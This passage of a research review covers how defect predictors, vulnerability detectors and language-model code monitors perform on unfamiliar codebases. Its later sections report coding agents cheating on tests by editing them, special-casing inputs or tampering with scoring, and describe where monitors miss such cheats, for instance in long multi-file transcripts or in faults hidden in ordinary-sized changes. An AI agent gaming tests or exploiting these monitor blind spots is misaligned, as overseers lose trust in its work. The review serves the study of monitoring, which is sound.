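Researchers had tested these methods on different projects and with different measures of success, so their results were hard to compare. Herbold and colleagues reimplemented 24 approaches published between 2008 and 2015 and ran them on 86 software releases from five datasets. They kept every version of the target project out of the training data. Where a paper did not prescribe a learning method, they tried six. They left out heterogeneous prediction because the benchmark did not mix datasets. The benchmark's coverage also ended before the bellwether work appeared.

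The first published ranking was wrong. Yuming Zhou of Nanjing University noticed that one approach had a better average than another but a worse rank. Herbold and two colleagues had mistaken test statistics from a software package for average ranks. This compressed the scale, so approaches with real differences ended up in the same group. *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"* (2017) gives a new ranking.

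Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu's rescaling stayed in first place, with an overall score of 0.917 out of 1, but its lead was small. Watanabe's version fell far down the ranking. Predictors trained on the target project itself came a close second, although their scores were inflated because they were trained and tested on parts of the same release. Pooling all the source data without correction ranked above 17 of the 24 approaches.

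The table compares the corrected figures for Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu's method with those for the untreated pooled data, which gives some indication of what rescaling does. Both use the naive Bayes learning method. The balance score combines the catch-rate with the share of clean files left unflagged, and is high only if both are high. Random guessing gives a balance score of about 0.5. Ranking ability is the chance that a randomly chosen defective file is ranked above a randomly chosen clean one.

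| Dataset | Releases | Balance score, untreated | Balance score, rescaled | Ranking ability, untreated | Ranking ability, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jureczko (open-source and student projects) | 62 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| NASA | 12 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| AEEEM (Java projects) | 5 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| NetGene (open-source projects) | 4 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
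| ReLink | 3 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

On the largest dataset, rescaling raised the balance score from worse than guessing to 0.62, while the ranking score hardly changed. The predictor already ranked the files fairly well without rescaling, so most of the gain probably came from a better cutoff between flagged and unflagged files. On the three ReLink projects, rescaling made both scores worse.

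The logarithm may explain some of the success, but the benchmark did not test it alone. On the Jureczko data, Turhan's filter, which uses a logarithm but no rescaling, had a balance score of 0.64, compared with 0.40 for Watanabe's method, which doesn't use a logarithm.

The filter was less reliable elsewhere. On the NetGene data, its balance score was 0.30, compared with 0.56 for untreated data. NetGene records 465 measures per file, so two files can be similar overall but differ widely on the few measures that matter for predicting defects.

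TCA+ ran only on the smallest dataset, ReLink, where its balance score was 0.40 against 0.68 for untreated data. ReLink has three projects, too few to judge the method by. TCA+ also scales poorly, which is why it has no results on the larger datasets. It has to solve a problem involving a table with a row and a column for every training file. For the 17,681 files in the Jureczko data, that table has more than 300 million entries. Herbold later tried again on a computing cluster and still had no result after 48 hours.

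The choice of learning method mattered as much as the choice of correction. With decision trees instead of naive Bayes, Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu's rescaling had a balance score of 0.12 on the NASA data, far worse than guessing. Testing a correction with only one learning method therefore gives little evidence about the correction itself.

Herbold and colleagues also applied the 2009 study's standard of 75% for precision, catch-rate and accuracy. The error in the ranking did not affect these results. At least one approach met the standard on 10 of the 86 releases. Nine of those ten releases had fewer than 100 files, and one had only ten files, so chance may explain some of the successes. Among the 65 larger releases, any approach met the standard on only one.

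The best individual approaches, including Turhan's filter, each met the standard on four releases, as did flagging every file. Flagging every file has a catch-rate of 100%, and its precision equals the share of files that are defective, which was 99% in one release of the Java library Xalan. Predictors trained on the target itself met the standard on at most 13 releases, so transfer was not the only difficulty.

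Many papers may have reported good results partly because of the projects they chose. When the benchmark used ten hand-picked Jureczko releases from an earlier paper, the average balance score over all approaches and learning methods was 0.43, compared with 0.38 on the full 62. Many papers in the field had used similarly small selections.

### Rules that need no training

In Herbold's cost benchmark of 26 approaches, flagging every file came first, scoring 0.994 out of 1. The score combined the cost of errors, the share of defects found in the first 20% of the code, and the defects found across every possible amount of code read.

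Only one approach ranked significantly higher than this rule on any measure, and only on one of the two datasets. It was a 2010 method that evolves its prediction formulas by trial and selection and treats a missed defect as 15 times as costly as a false alarm. Even on that dataset, its average cost was higher than the rule's (0.82 against 0.72). It ranked higher because the statistical test counts how many competitors a method beats on each project and ignores the margin.

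Nine approaches performed as well as flagging every file when a team could read only 20% of the code. All nine used a learning method that gave every or nearly every file the same label. The benchmark ordered files with the same label from shortest to longest, and the nine approaches' high scores came from that ordering. The original papers for only 6 of the 26 approaches considered cost or effort.

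*How Far We Have Progressed in the Journey* (Zhou et al., 2018) tested two rules that rank files by length alone and need no source project. One ranks the largest files as most likely to be defective, because more code leaves room for more bugs. The other ranks the smallest first, which suits a team with limited reading time because small files tend to have more defects per line. These rules performed as well as most published cross-project predictors, or better, but the comparison used figures from the original papers, which had different experimental set-ups.

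*Revisiting Supervised and Unsupervised Methods for Effort-Aware Cross-Project Defect Prediction* (Ni, Xia and colleagues, 2020) reran the comparison on 82 releases with four trained approaches. The largest-first rule had a ranking ability of 0.73 or 0.74 on every dataset, compared with 0.53 to 0.70 for the trained approaches.

This comparison was unfair to the trained approaches because Ni and colleagues had chosen the four best from Herbold's uncorrected ranking, in versions that used decision trees or a similar method. In the correction, rescaling with naive Bayes has a ranking ability of 0.73 to 0.77 on the same four datasets. It equals the largest-first rule on two of them and beats it by 0.03 or 0.04 on the other two. Even in this fairer comparison, the source data and the other measures, as many as 70 per file, add little.

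Ni and colleagues show that the size rules have practical drawbacks. The largest half of the files contained 72% to 78% of the defective ones, but also 86% to 93% of the code. Flagging that half saved almost no reading and, on average, wrongly flagged 33% to 46% of the clean files. Few developers would persist with reading the smallest files first, because in the NASA data they would have read an average of 1,268 clean modules before reaching the first defective one, compared with 4 to 33 for the trained approaches.

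Ni and colleagues then combined a trained predictor with file length. Their method first separates the files that the predictor considers defective from the rest. When reading time is limited, it orders each group by predicted probability divided by length. A 200-line file with a 60% chance of being defective comes before a 900-line file with a 90% chance, because its probability per line is three times as high. In most comparisons that took reading effort into account, this method clearly beat smallest-first. A trained predictor can therefore improve on file length alone, at least when its users also take length into account.

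*Toward a consistent performance evaluation for defect prediction models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared prominent recent predictors with a simple rule that needs no labelled defects. The comparison held inspection effort equal across methods, because otherwise a predictor with a low threshold scores better just by making people read more code. This changed the ranking of the methods considerably, and most of the predictors did no better than the simple rule.

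### What the remedies suggest for code monitors

None of these studies tested a code monitor, so the parallels here are inferences.

The closest equivalent of rescaling is again to reset the alarm threshold using the company's own unlabelled changes. If unfamiliar code raises all suspicion scores by 20 points, moving the threshold from 60 to 80 restores the false-alarm rate and the catch-rate. But if only the scores of harmless changes rise, the same move restores the false-alarm rate and lowers the catch-rate, from 85% to 70% in the example at the start. When bad changes are rare, the unlabelled scores look almost the same in both cases, so the company needs some known faults to tell which case applies.

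One way to apply the idea behind Turhan's filter to code monitors is to rely on test results from similar code. A company with results from several codebases could use a classifier to try to tell their changes from its own, and give more weight to the codebases where the classifier often fails to do so. The filter did poorly on NetGene, which is a reason to compare only a few features known to affect the catch-rate, such as the size of a change and whether the fault is visible in the changed lines.

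For a code monitor, the closest equivalent of matching differently named measures is matching fault categories, since one company's "access control" faults may be another's "authorisation" faults. Matching categories by how often they occur would repeat the weakness of heterogeneous prediction, because unrelated faults can be equally common. Matching them by definition is safer, and a company has few enough categories to do it by hand.

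A developer that tests its monitor in many codebases could also look for a bellwether, a codebase where the catch-rate is usually close to the average of the others, and use it for quick checks of each new version. The match could be luck, so the developer should confirm the choice on codebases that weren't used to make it.

The size rules are a simple baseline for any monitor. In the payment system described earlier, the monitor raised about 217 alarms. If the flagged changes average 60 lines, reviewers read about 13,000 lines. With the same effort, they could read the ten largest changes at 1,300 lines each, or several hundred of the smallest. If either choice finds nearly as many planted faults as the monitor, the monitor adds little.

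Such a result could also reveal a flaw in the test. If testers plant faults by adding 50 lines to changes that usually have ten, a monitor could catch most of them just by flagging unusually long changes. It could then miss the same faults in a codebase where agents hide them in changes of ordinary size.

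## Vulnerability and bug detectors on unseen projects and languages

A detector trained on labelled code can learn this kind of shortcut. Most recent vulnerability detectors are neural networks that take the text of a function as input and label it vulnerable or harmless. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested several of them on code from outside their training data. Many did far worse there, even though their input, unlike that of the defect predictors, includes the fault itself.

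### High scores on familiar data

*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called BenchVul. It contains 50 vulnerable functions and their corrected versions for each of 25 dangerous kinds of weakness, so a detector that guesses at random is right about half the time. The functions come from seven public datasets, and language models wrote more where those had too few good examples. Seven researchers checked a sample of 275 pairs and accepted 92% of them.

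The team trained six language models on each of eight datasets, then tested each model on held-out functions from its own dataset and on BenchVul. The table shows the accuracy of UniXcoder, a small model pretrained on code. The second column is the share of each dataset's examples that earlier reviewers found to be genuine vulnerability fixes.

| Training data | Valid examples | Own data | BenchVul | BenchVul, C and C++ only |
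|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 25% | 77.6% | 51.9% | 55.2% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 36% | 59.5% | 52.3% | 51.7% |
| CVEfixes | 52% | 71.3% | 60.7% | 62.1% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 58.8% | 61.9% | 69.7% |
| PrimeVul | 86% | 54.9% | 64% | 70.6% |
| CleanVul | 91% | 66.5% | 69.5% | 67.4% |
| SafeCoder | not given | 71.3% | 71.6% | 67.6% |
| TitanVul | not given | 58.4% | 76.7% | 73.0% |

The model trained on BigVul did best on its own data and barely better than guessing on BenchVul. Its catch-rate there was 91%, but it flagged about 87% of the corrected functions. On the C and C++ functions alone, it caught 99% of the vulnerable ones, compared with 56% for the model trained on TitanVul. Anyone comparing only catch-rates would choose the BigVul model, although its false-alarm rate was 88%, against 10% for the TitanVul model.

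The team built TitanVul, a dataset of 38,863 vulnerable functions with their fixes, from the same seven sources. They used language models to discard supposed fixes that were unrelated to security or made no sense without other code. Oddly, a detector did 18 points better on BenchVul than on held-out functions from TitanVul. Wrong labels in the TitanVul test could partly explain this. If a third of those labels were wrong at random, a detector with a true accuracy of 77% would score about 59%. The held-out functions may also be harder to classify.

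Accuracy on BenchVul rises with the share of valid examples in the training data, and Li and colleagues conclude that data quality matters more than quantity. A model trained on all the public datasets together reached only 64.7%. But the datasets also differ in language. DiverseVul and PrimeVul consist mostly of C and C++, and the models trained on them gained about 7 or 8 points when the test included only those languages. Clean data also didn't help every model. CodeBERT, another small model, flagged almost nothing after training on TitanVul and scored 50.4%.

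Adding 100 synthetic vulnerable functions of each kind to TitanVul raised UniXcoder's accuracy on BenchVul from 76.7% to 87.4%. Some of this gain may come from UniXcoder learning how a language model writes vulnerable code, because the same method produced part of BenchVul. The seven public datasets together had only 21 examples of passwords written directly into the code, so at least 29 of BenchVul's 50 must be synthetic. Accuracy on this kind rose from 60% to 83%.

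### Recent vulnerabilities in Linux and Chromium

BenchVul shares no functions with the training sets, but it does draw on the same public datasets, so many of its projects may be familiar. Lu and Lagaisse (2025), in *From Lab to Reality*, tested detectors on newer code. They first trained four detectors on each of four datasets and tested every combination. Their measure was F1, which is high only if precision and catch-rate are both high:

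F1 = 2 × precision × catch-rate / (precision + catch-rate)

The detector LineVul scored 94.5 out of 100 after training and testing on Juliet, a large set of synthetic programs. The same model scored 54.0 on Devign, 10.7 on BigVul and 51.2 on ICVul, three datasets of real code. It did no better on any of them than flagging every function, which would score about 63 on Devign, 11 on BigVul and 58 on ICVul. That baseline is much lower on BigVul because only 6% of its functions are vulnerable, so the model's 10.7 there is not its worst result.

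For the newer code, the researchers collected 200 vulnerabilities in Linux and Chromium that became public from May 2025 onwards. Their test set has 13,326 functions, about 2% of them vulnerable. They tested two detectors, LineVul and ReVeal, each in four versions, one trained on each of the four datasets. F1 ranged from 3.5 to 8.7. Six of the eight versions scored between 3.5 and 4.4, when flagging every function would score about 4. The two trained on BigVul did somewhat better.

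These scores are so low partly because vulnerable functions are so rare. The precision, catch-rate and accuracy reported for ReVeal trained on BigVul also imply its false-alarm rate:

| | BigVul | Recent Linux and Chromium code |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-rate | 35% | 24% |
| False-alarm rate | 9% | 8% |
| F1 | 23.6 | 8.7 |

If vulnerable functions had been as common in the new code as in BigVul, the rates in the last column would have given an F1 of about 19. The rarity of vulnerable functions in the new code therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the fall in F1. The detector was already poor, and it performed only moderately worse on the new code.

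The catch-rate of LineVul trained on BigVul fell from 86% to 35%, and its precision fell from 97% to 4%. It flagged at least one affected function for 76% of the vulnerabilities in Chromium but for none of the 100 in Linux. The version trained on ICVul did better in Linux, at 96%, than in Chromium, at 50%. For both versions, a catch-rate measured in one of the two projects would have been badly wrong for the other.

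The new test set also includes 263 functions in two versions, before and after the fix. Comparing the two versions isolates the fault's effect, much as planting a defect does. No trained detector flagged the vulnerable version and passed the corrected one in more than 5.4% of pairs. LineVul trained on BigVul did so in 2.3%. If it had flagged functions at random at its actual rate of about 35%, it would have got about 23% of pairs right. It must have given both versions the same answer nearly every time, so its answers depended on something other than the fault.

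Lu and Lagaisse also tested four open-weight language models without training them on labelled vulnerabilities. With a plain instruction, these models found between 5% and 34% of the vulnerabilities, and none got more than 6% of the pairs right under any instruction. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and were given one function at a time, so their results are weak evidence of the catch-rates of current monitors.

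### The claim that clean data limits the loss to 4–6%

In *Data and Context Matter*, Safdar, Mateen and colleagues (2025) report that clean, diverse training data nearly solves the problem. Their dataset, VulGate, has 236,663 C and C++ functions from 792 projects, and about half of the functions are vulnerable. Many of the vulnerable functions have a harmless near-copy that may differ by a single line, which should make style less useful to a detector.

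The claimed loss of 4–6% is the difference between F1 on BigVul and F1 on PrimeVul, which was 94.7 against 89.1 for one detector and 91 against 87 for another. This is a weak test of transfer, because PrimeVul is one of VulGate's own sources, although the researchers removed shared functions. The BigVul scores also seem to come from versions trained before VulGate entered the experiments. A better comparison is with the first detector's results on VulGate's held-out functions:

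| Test functions | Vulnerable | Harmless | Catch-rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulGate, held out | 11,726 | 11,941 | 90.0% | 87.7% | 88.9 |
| PrimeVul | 7,422 | 7,164 | 91.3% | 87.1% | 89.1 |
| Recent Linux code | 78 | 1,805 | 64.1% | 93.7% | 76.4 |
| Written by Claude | 150 | 150 | 50.0% | 92.0% | 64.8 |

By this comparison, the catch-rate did not fall on PrimeVul, but it fell by 26 points on recent Linux code and by 40 on code written by the language model Claude. Safdar and colleagues attribute the low Linux figure to the small test set, but a small test set makes the estimate uncertain (about 53% to 75% here) without pushing it down. On the Linux code, the detector wrongly flagged only about three of 1,805 harmless functions (roughly 0.2%), compared with 12% in VulGate. It behaved as if its threshold had been raised, so a lower threshold might have caught some of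 the vulnerabilities it missed.

The paper contrasts its result with an earlier benchmark in which similar detectors scored only about 21 on PrimeVul. But about half the functions in the new test are vulnerable, compared with 3% in the full PrimeVul dataset. At 3%, the new detector's catch-rate and false-alarm rate would give an F1 of about 28, so most of its apparent advantage comes from the higher share of vulnerable functions in the test. The paper also doesn't explain why the PrimeVul test set has more vulnerable functions than the 6,968 it lists for the whole of PrimeVul.

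### From one programming language to another

*VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li et al., 2025) tested whether a detector can find vulnerabilities in a language missing from its labelled examples. The researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model on worked explanations of why code in Python, C and C++ was or wasn't vulnerable. Two larger models wrote the explanations, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right answer. On the test in Java, the missing language, the model beat every other system they tried, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

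To test whether the explanations mattered, a second version was trained to give the answer directly. It did worse overall, and the gap was especially clear on kinds of vulnerability absent from the training data. Reasoning about what a program does could well transfer better than recognising what vulnerable code looks like, because the same mistake can look different in another language. But the result covers only one base model and one set of training data.

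The Java result is weaker evidence of transfer to a new language than it seems, because all 5,809 Java test cases come from Juliet, a family of synthetic tests whose C and C++ programs were in the training data. The researchers removed comments, renamed telling identifiers and dropped whole samples if a run of at least 20 tokens (words or symbols) appeared in both the training and test sets, but the tests were still of a familiar kind. The base model had also almost certainly been trained on plenty of ordinary Java.

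One also cannot fairly compare its score on Java with its scores on the other languages, because the test sets differ in much more than language. The Python test has only 142 cases, which are on average less than a third as long as the Java cases. The C and C++ test mixes Juliet programs with long functions from real projects. For example, a detector that caught 90% of synthetic faults and 50% of real ones in every language would catch 90% on an all-synthetic Java test but 60% on a C test where three-quarters of the faults are real. A fair comparison would use the same faults, planted in equivalent programs in each language.

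### False alarms across whole projects

Nie and colleagues also ran their detector on five real projects containing vulnerabilities prepared for a competition. For each function, the detector received the code on several paths leading to it and could request more. The researchers gave o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same access.

In FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 1,834 of 3,347 functions, and o3 wrongly flagged 1,057. The study counted a vulnerability as found if a system flagged any function that the official fix changed. A system that flagged 55% of functions at random would find 55% of vulnerabilities whose fix changed one function and 80% of those whose fix changed two.

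The specialised detector raised fewer false alarms than either general model, but it missed vulnerabilities in the web server Nginx that the general models found. Both general models seemed to use details of how Nginx processes request headers that weren't in the code they were given, and the researchers suspect that these details came from training data. Training data wouldn't include a company's private code, so a model's catch-rate on a famous open-source project may overstate its catch-rate on that code.

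### When another project's data makes a detector worse

A company with a few labelled faults of its own can add labelled faults from another project. Rao and Chimalakonda (2026) measured how often this causes negative transfer, where the added data makes results worse. They studied bug localisation, in which a model reads a bug report and ranks a project's files by how likely they are to contain the bug. This is easier than a monitor's task in one respect, because somebody has already noticed that a bug exists.

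The study used 13 open-source Python projects, ranging from 35,000 to 572,000 lines, and 63 pairs of a source and a target. It compared three models:

- BLAZE measures how similar a bug report is to each file, using a general-purpose code model that stays fixed and small added parts that learn from the project data.
- TRANP-CNN learns its own way of scoring each report and file.
- COOBA also learns its own scoring, and its training penalises it for keeping information that reveals which project the code came from.

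For each pair, the researchers trained each model separately on about 20% of the target's bug reports, on those reports plus all of the source's, and on the source's reports alone. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct file, so a correct file in first place counts as 1 and one in fifth place as 0.2.

| | TRANP-CNN | BLAZE | COOBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target reports only | 0.165 | 0.269 | 0.138 |
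| Target and source reports | 0.214 | 0.298 | 0.156 |
| Source reports only | 0.038 | 0.210 | 0.027 |
| Pairs with negative transfer | 9.5% | 30.2% | 30.2% |

Adding source data helped all three models on average, but only TRANP-CNN's gain remains statistically significant when the test accounts for many pairs sharing a target. A pair counts as negative transfer if the added data lowered the score by more than 0.01. The researchers trained each model only once per setting, so chance may explain some of the smaller losses.

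The models often disagreed about whether a source project helped, hurt or made little difference. BLAZE and COOBA agreed on 44% of source-target pairs, and each agreed with TRANP-CNN on 54%. Given how often each model gained and lost, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 37% to 44% of pairs. With the web framework Wagtail as the source and Docker Compose as the target, BLAZE's score rose by 0.016 while COOBA's fell from 0.445 to 0.205. A report that one project's data helped a model on another project is therefore weak evidence that it would help a different model.

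Project traits were little help in choosing a source. Rao and Chimalakonda trained a simple classifier to tell each source's files from the target's, and used its accuracy to measure how different the projects were. That accuracy had no significant relationship with the gain, but it was at least 97.6% for every pair, which left little room for one. The earlier suggestion that a company favour codebases a classifier confuses with its own would fail here, because the classifier rarely confused any pair. It could work only if the classifier used a short list of features that overlap between projects.

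Picking the source with the most bug reports, or the one hardest to tell apart from the target, found the best source for only two to five of the 13 targets. The choice made little difference for BLAZE and TRANP-CNN, since even a random source gave about 90% of the best available score. For COOBA, a random source gave 78%. A model's success within the source project didn't predict its success on the target either. For TRANP-CNN and COOBA, the sources where the model did best tended to give lower scores on the target, though not lower gain.

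BLAZE's score rose by more than 0.01 in 63% of pairs where the source and target projects came from the same field, compared with 42% of other pairs. But all the same-field pairs were data-science projects, so the advantage may be specific to that field. The clearest predictor of improvement was the number of labelled bugs in the target project, with both TRANP-CNN and BLAZE gaining most when there were few.

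The tests with source reports alone most closely match the situation of a company that adopts a detector without labelling anything. In these tests, BLAZE kept 78% of the score it reached with target reports, while the other two models kept 20% to 23%. This may be because BLAZE relies on a general model instead of a scoring rule learned from one project. But that general model also chose the 300 candidate files that all three models ranked, which may have favoured BLAZE. These popular projects were also probably in the general model's training data.

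### What explains the losses

Bad training data can make a detector appear to fail at transfer in two ways. If copies of a function appear in both the training and test portions of a dataset, the detector scores too high on that dataset and then lower on any independent test. Li and colleagues found that 54% of the pairs in CVEfixes were repeats. Wrong labels can also teach the detector to recognize something other than vulnerabilities, so that it never had the skill its score suggested.

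The same study removed 94% of BigVul's pairs because the code was identical before and after the fix. BigVul deliberately includes, as harmless examples, functions that a fix left unchanged, and their number nearly matches the number of pairs removed. These pairs can't be used to compare a fault with its correction, but they aren't evidence of mass duplication.

Cleaner data seems to help, but it can't be the whole remedy, because the detector trained on VulGate still lost a quarter or more of its catch-rate on recent Linux code and on Claude's code. A clean dataset can still have a recognisable style, and a detector can learn that style together with the faults. The best evidence for this explanation is that detectors rarely distinguished a vulnerable function from its corrected version. Bad labels could also have caused that, but detectors trained on ICVul, whose labels were carefully filtered,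 failed the test too.

Missing context is a weaker explanation for a drop in catch-rate between codebases, because it lowers the catch-rate in the source as well. Safdar and colleagues doubled the amount of code their detector could read at once, and its F1 on BigVul rose from 88.8 to 94.7. Both scores come from the same dataset, so they don't show that context improves transfer. Missing context can explain the drop only if more of the faults in the target depend on other files, as Yang and colleagues found in proprietary repositories.

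Vulnerabilities are harder to detect in some codebases than in others. All four language models that had not been trained on either project's labeled examples found a larger share of the vulnerabilities in Linux than in Chromium. Accuracy also varies with the type of fault. UniXcoder trained on TitanVul was right 93% of the time on SQL injection, where an attacker slips commands into a database query, but only 58% on code that uses memory after releasing it. Its overall rate would therefore be lower on a codebase with more memory faults, even if its accuracy on each type of fault stayed the same.

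For detectors trained on labelled vulnerabilities, poor data and learned style probably cause most of the real loss of skill, but these studies changed too many things at once to show how much each contributes. A general language model without such training avoids the most direct form of both problems. Differences in difficulty and context still affect it, though, and reweighting by case mix only partly corrects for these differences.

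## Experiments with language-model monitors in several coding environments

Since late 2025, several studies have used a general language model as a monitor with the same instructions in different coding environments, so that only the work it reads changes. Most of them test whether the monitor notices cheating, where an agent gets credit for a task without doing what the task asks. The monitor reads a transcript of the agent's messages, commands and edits.

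### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

Measuring a catch-rate requires knowing which transcripts contain cheating, and reviewers often disagree about what counts. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoid this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by creating tasks that no honest solution can pass. They started with coding tasks that had automatic tests and used a language model to alter the tests so that they contradicted the written task. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong answer, such as 3 where the correct count is 2. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different answers to the same question. They told the agents to follow the written task and to stop if the tests were flawed, so any agent that passed must have cheated.

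The tasks were 103 hard programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench, each solved in a single short file, and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, in which the agent fixes a real bug in an open-source project with many files. Zhong and colleagues discarded any altered SWE-bench task that the original fix, or no change at all, could still pass. They could not make this check for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions, so its labels are slightly less certain.

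Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 then served as monitors, with identical instructions.

| | LiveCodeBench (one file) | SWE-bench (many files) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating transcripts | 193 | 2,371 |
| Catch-rate, Claude Sonnet 4 | 86–89% | 42–50% |
| Catch-rate, Claude Opus 4 | 86–89% | 57–65% |

Someone who had tested Sonnet 4 only on LiveCodeBench would have expected it to miss about 300 of the SWE-bench cheats, but it missed roughly 1,200 to 1,400. Chance can't explain the gap, because the margin of error on 193 cases is only about 5 percentage points.

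The monitors also read 2,850 transcripts from the unaltered tasks. Zhong and colleagues checked some of the transcripts that the monitors flagged, and most contained real cheating, so the share flagged is only an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. Without the true rate, we can't tell how much of the drop in catch-rate occurred because the monitors flagged long transcripts less readily, and how much because they were worse at distinguishing cheating from honest work.

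### Why two environments cannot isolate the cause

At least three things changed between LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, including the size of the task and the agents' behaviour. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, so the two sets of transcripts probably contain different shares of each agent's work.

The kinds of cheating probably changed too. Zhong and colleagues distinguish four:

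- editing the tests
- special-casing, where the code recognises a test's input and returns the answer that the test expects
- redefining comparison so that unequal values count as equal
- recording extra information, such as the number of calls so far, to give different answers to the same question.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of their cheats.

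The invented figures below show how two quite different explanations could produce the same drop.

| | Short tasks | Multi-file tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cheats that are special-casing | 90% | 30% |
| Share that are edited tests | 10% | 70% |
| **If only the case mix matters** | | |
| Special-casing caught | 94% | 94% |
| Edited tests caught | 34% | 34% |
| **If only the environment matters** | | |
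| Special-casing caught | 88% | 52% |
| Edited tests caught | 88% | 52% |
| **Overall catch-rate under either explanation** | 88% | 52% |

If the catch-rate depends only on the mix of cheats, a company can reweight the measured rates to match its own mix. But reweighting leaves the estimate at 88% if the catch-rate depends only on the coding environment, and that is far too high for multi-file work.

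A catch-rate for each kind of cheating in each environment would distinguish the two explanations. Zhong and colleagues sorted the SWE-bench cheats by kind but did not publish a catch-rate for each kind. If the rate fell from one environment to another even within a single kind, the next step would be to compare transcripts of similar length from the same agent. A cleaner experiment would be to plant the same special case in a one-file program and in a large repository, then run the monitor on both.

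A monitor's catch-rate can vary greatly with the kind of cheating, even when nothing else changes. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, tested monitors on an office task in which an agent matches orders to delivery records and sees a score for the share of orders completed. The monitor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught all ten scripted examples of two tricks that its instructions named. It caught none of 30 examples of another trick, in which the agent raised its score by completing extra orders that weren't part of the task. The monitor usually described this behaviour correctly but did not call it manipulation, even when its instructions defined manipulation broadly enough to include it.

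Kezendirane's study also shows why scripted examples can overstate a monitor's catch rate. When a small model cheated without prompting, using the same two named tricks, the monitor caught only 9 of 14 attempts. It wrongly flagged 1 of 35 honest failures.

### Results from newer monitors

Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 date from 2025, and newer models do better on short tasks. In *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 monitored agents on the altered LiveCodeBench tasks. It caught all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. The 95% interval for its catch-rate is about 93% to 100%, above the 2025 monitors' catch-rates of 86–89%.

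These were easy cases, however. All 55 cheats were special-casing, and no agent passed a conflicting task. When Ghosh asked the agents for a final report, they admitted every special case, and the monitor caught all 55 from the reports alone. Sonnet 5.5 had itself written the code in 47 of these cases, so this test shows no sign of the leniency towards a model's own work that *Self-Attribution Bias* found. Ghosh did not use SWE-bench tasks, so the study doesn't show whether the gap between short and multi-file tasks has closed.

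Other recent evidence suggests that a gap remains for longer work, at least for inexpensive models. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with the same instructions and threshold on 5,021 transcripts from six public datasets. Two of the datasets, MALT and TRACE, contain long transcripts of agents using tools over many steps. The table shows the share of all transcripts, cheating and clean, that each model labelled correctly. It omits one model that its provider withdrew before testing finished.

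| Monitor | Accuracy on the other four datasets | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.1% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 73.6% | 83.0% |

The catch-rates of the top four models were 25 to 28 points lower on MALT and TRACE, and GPT-5 Nano moved from last to first. This is partly because it raises alarms much more readily, which helps where the others miss many cases. Its overall false-alarm rate is 35%, against 2–6% for the others. But GPT-5 Nano also got better at scoring cheating transcripts above clean ones on MALT and TRACE, while the other four got worse.

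Quan and colleagues warn that the two groups of datasets differ in much more than length, including the kinds of cheating, the format of the transcripts, how researchers induced the cheating and how they labelled it. The kind of cheating could easily contribute. The top four models were right on 98% to 100% of cases where the agent rewrote the code that computes its score, but on only 54% to 72% of cases where it interfered with the surrounding test system. (There were at most 43 of the latter.)

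Monitors trained on labelled transcripts can learn the style of a dataset, as the vulnerability detectors did. Quan and colleagues trained a small model on five of the six datasets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this with each dataset left out in turn. The chance that the model scored a random cheating transcript above a random clean one averaged 86% before training and 90% after. When the test transcripts came from the same datasets as the training ones, it averaged 99.7%. The two averages aren't exactly comparable, but a developer who ran only the easier test would think the monitor was nearly perfect. On one dataset, training on the other five clearly lowered the figure, from 87% to 73%.

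The case mix can also shift when a company changes its agent. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) used language models to audit 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. Claude Fable 5 cheated on 73% of the compared tasks it passed in SWE-Bench Pro, while its successor, Fable 5.1, cheated on 11%. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 cheated on only 1.5%, so a monitor's precision would differ greatly between the two benchmarks even if its catch-rate stayed the same. Luo and colleagues compared their judges with human labels on only 39 transcripts, too few to show whether the judges' catch-rate varied between benchmarks.

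### Scanners frozen before the test

A monitor's developers may adjust its instructions until it does well on the transcripts they have. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, guarded against this by freezing the monitors' instructions before the final test. Their monitors, which they call scanners, look for flaws in a benchmark rather than misbehaviour by an agent. They cover four flaws: the agent could access the answers, the agent could guess the answers, the task did not specify the answer's format, and a required tool failed. Access to the answers is the closest to what a code monitor looks for.

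The team developed the instructions using transcripts from five benchmarks and artificial examples of the flaws. The final test used new tasks from two of those benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and CORE-Bench, and tasks from three benchmarks not used in development: KernelBench (code for graphics processors), CVE-Bench (attacks on websites with known vulnerabilities) and Tau2 (customer service). Human reviewers graded a sample with a larger share of flagged transcripts than the full set, and the researchers weighted the results to correct for this.

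| Flaw (verified cases in the test) | Scanner model | Catch-rate, development | Catch-rate, test (95% interval) | False-alarm rate, development | False-alarm rate, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
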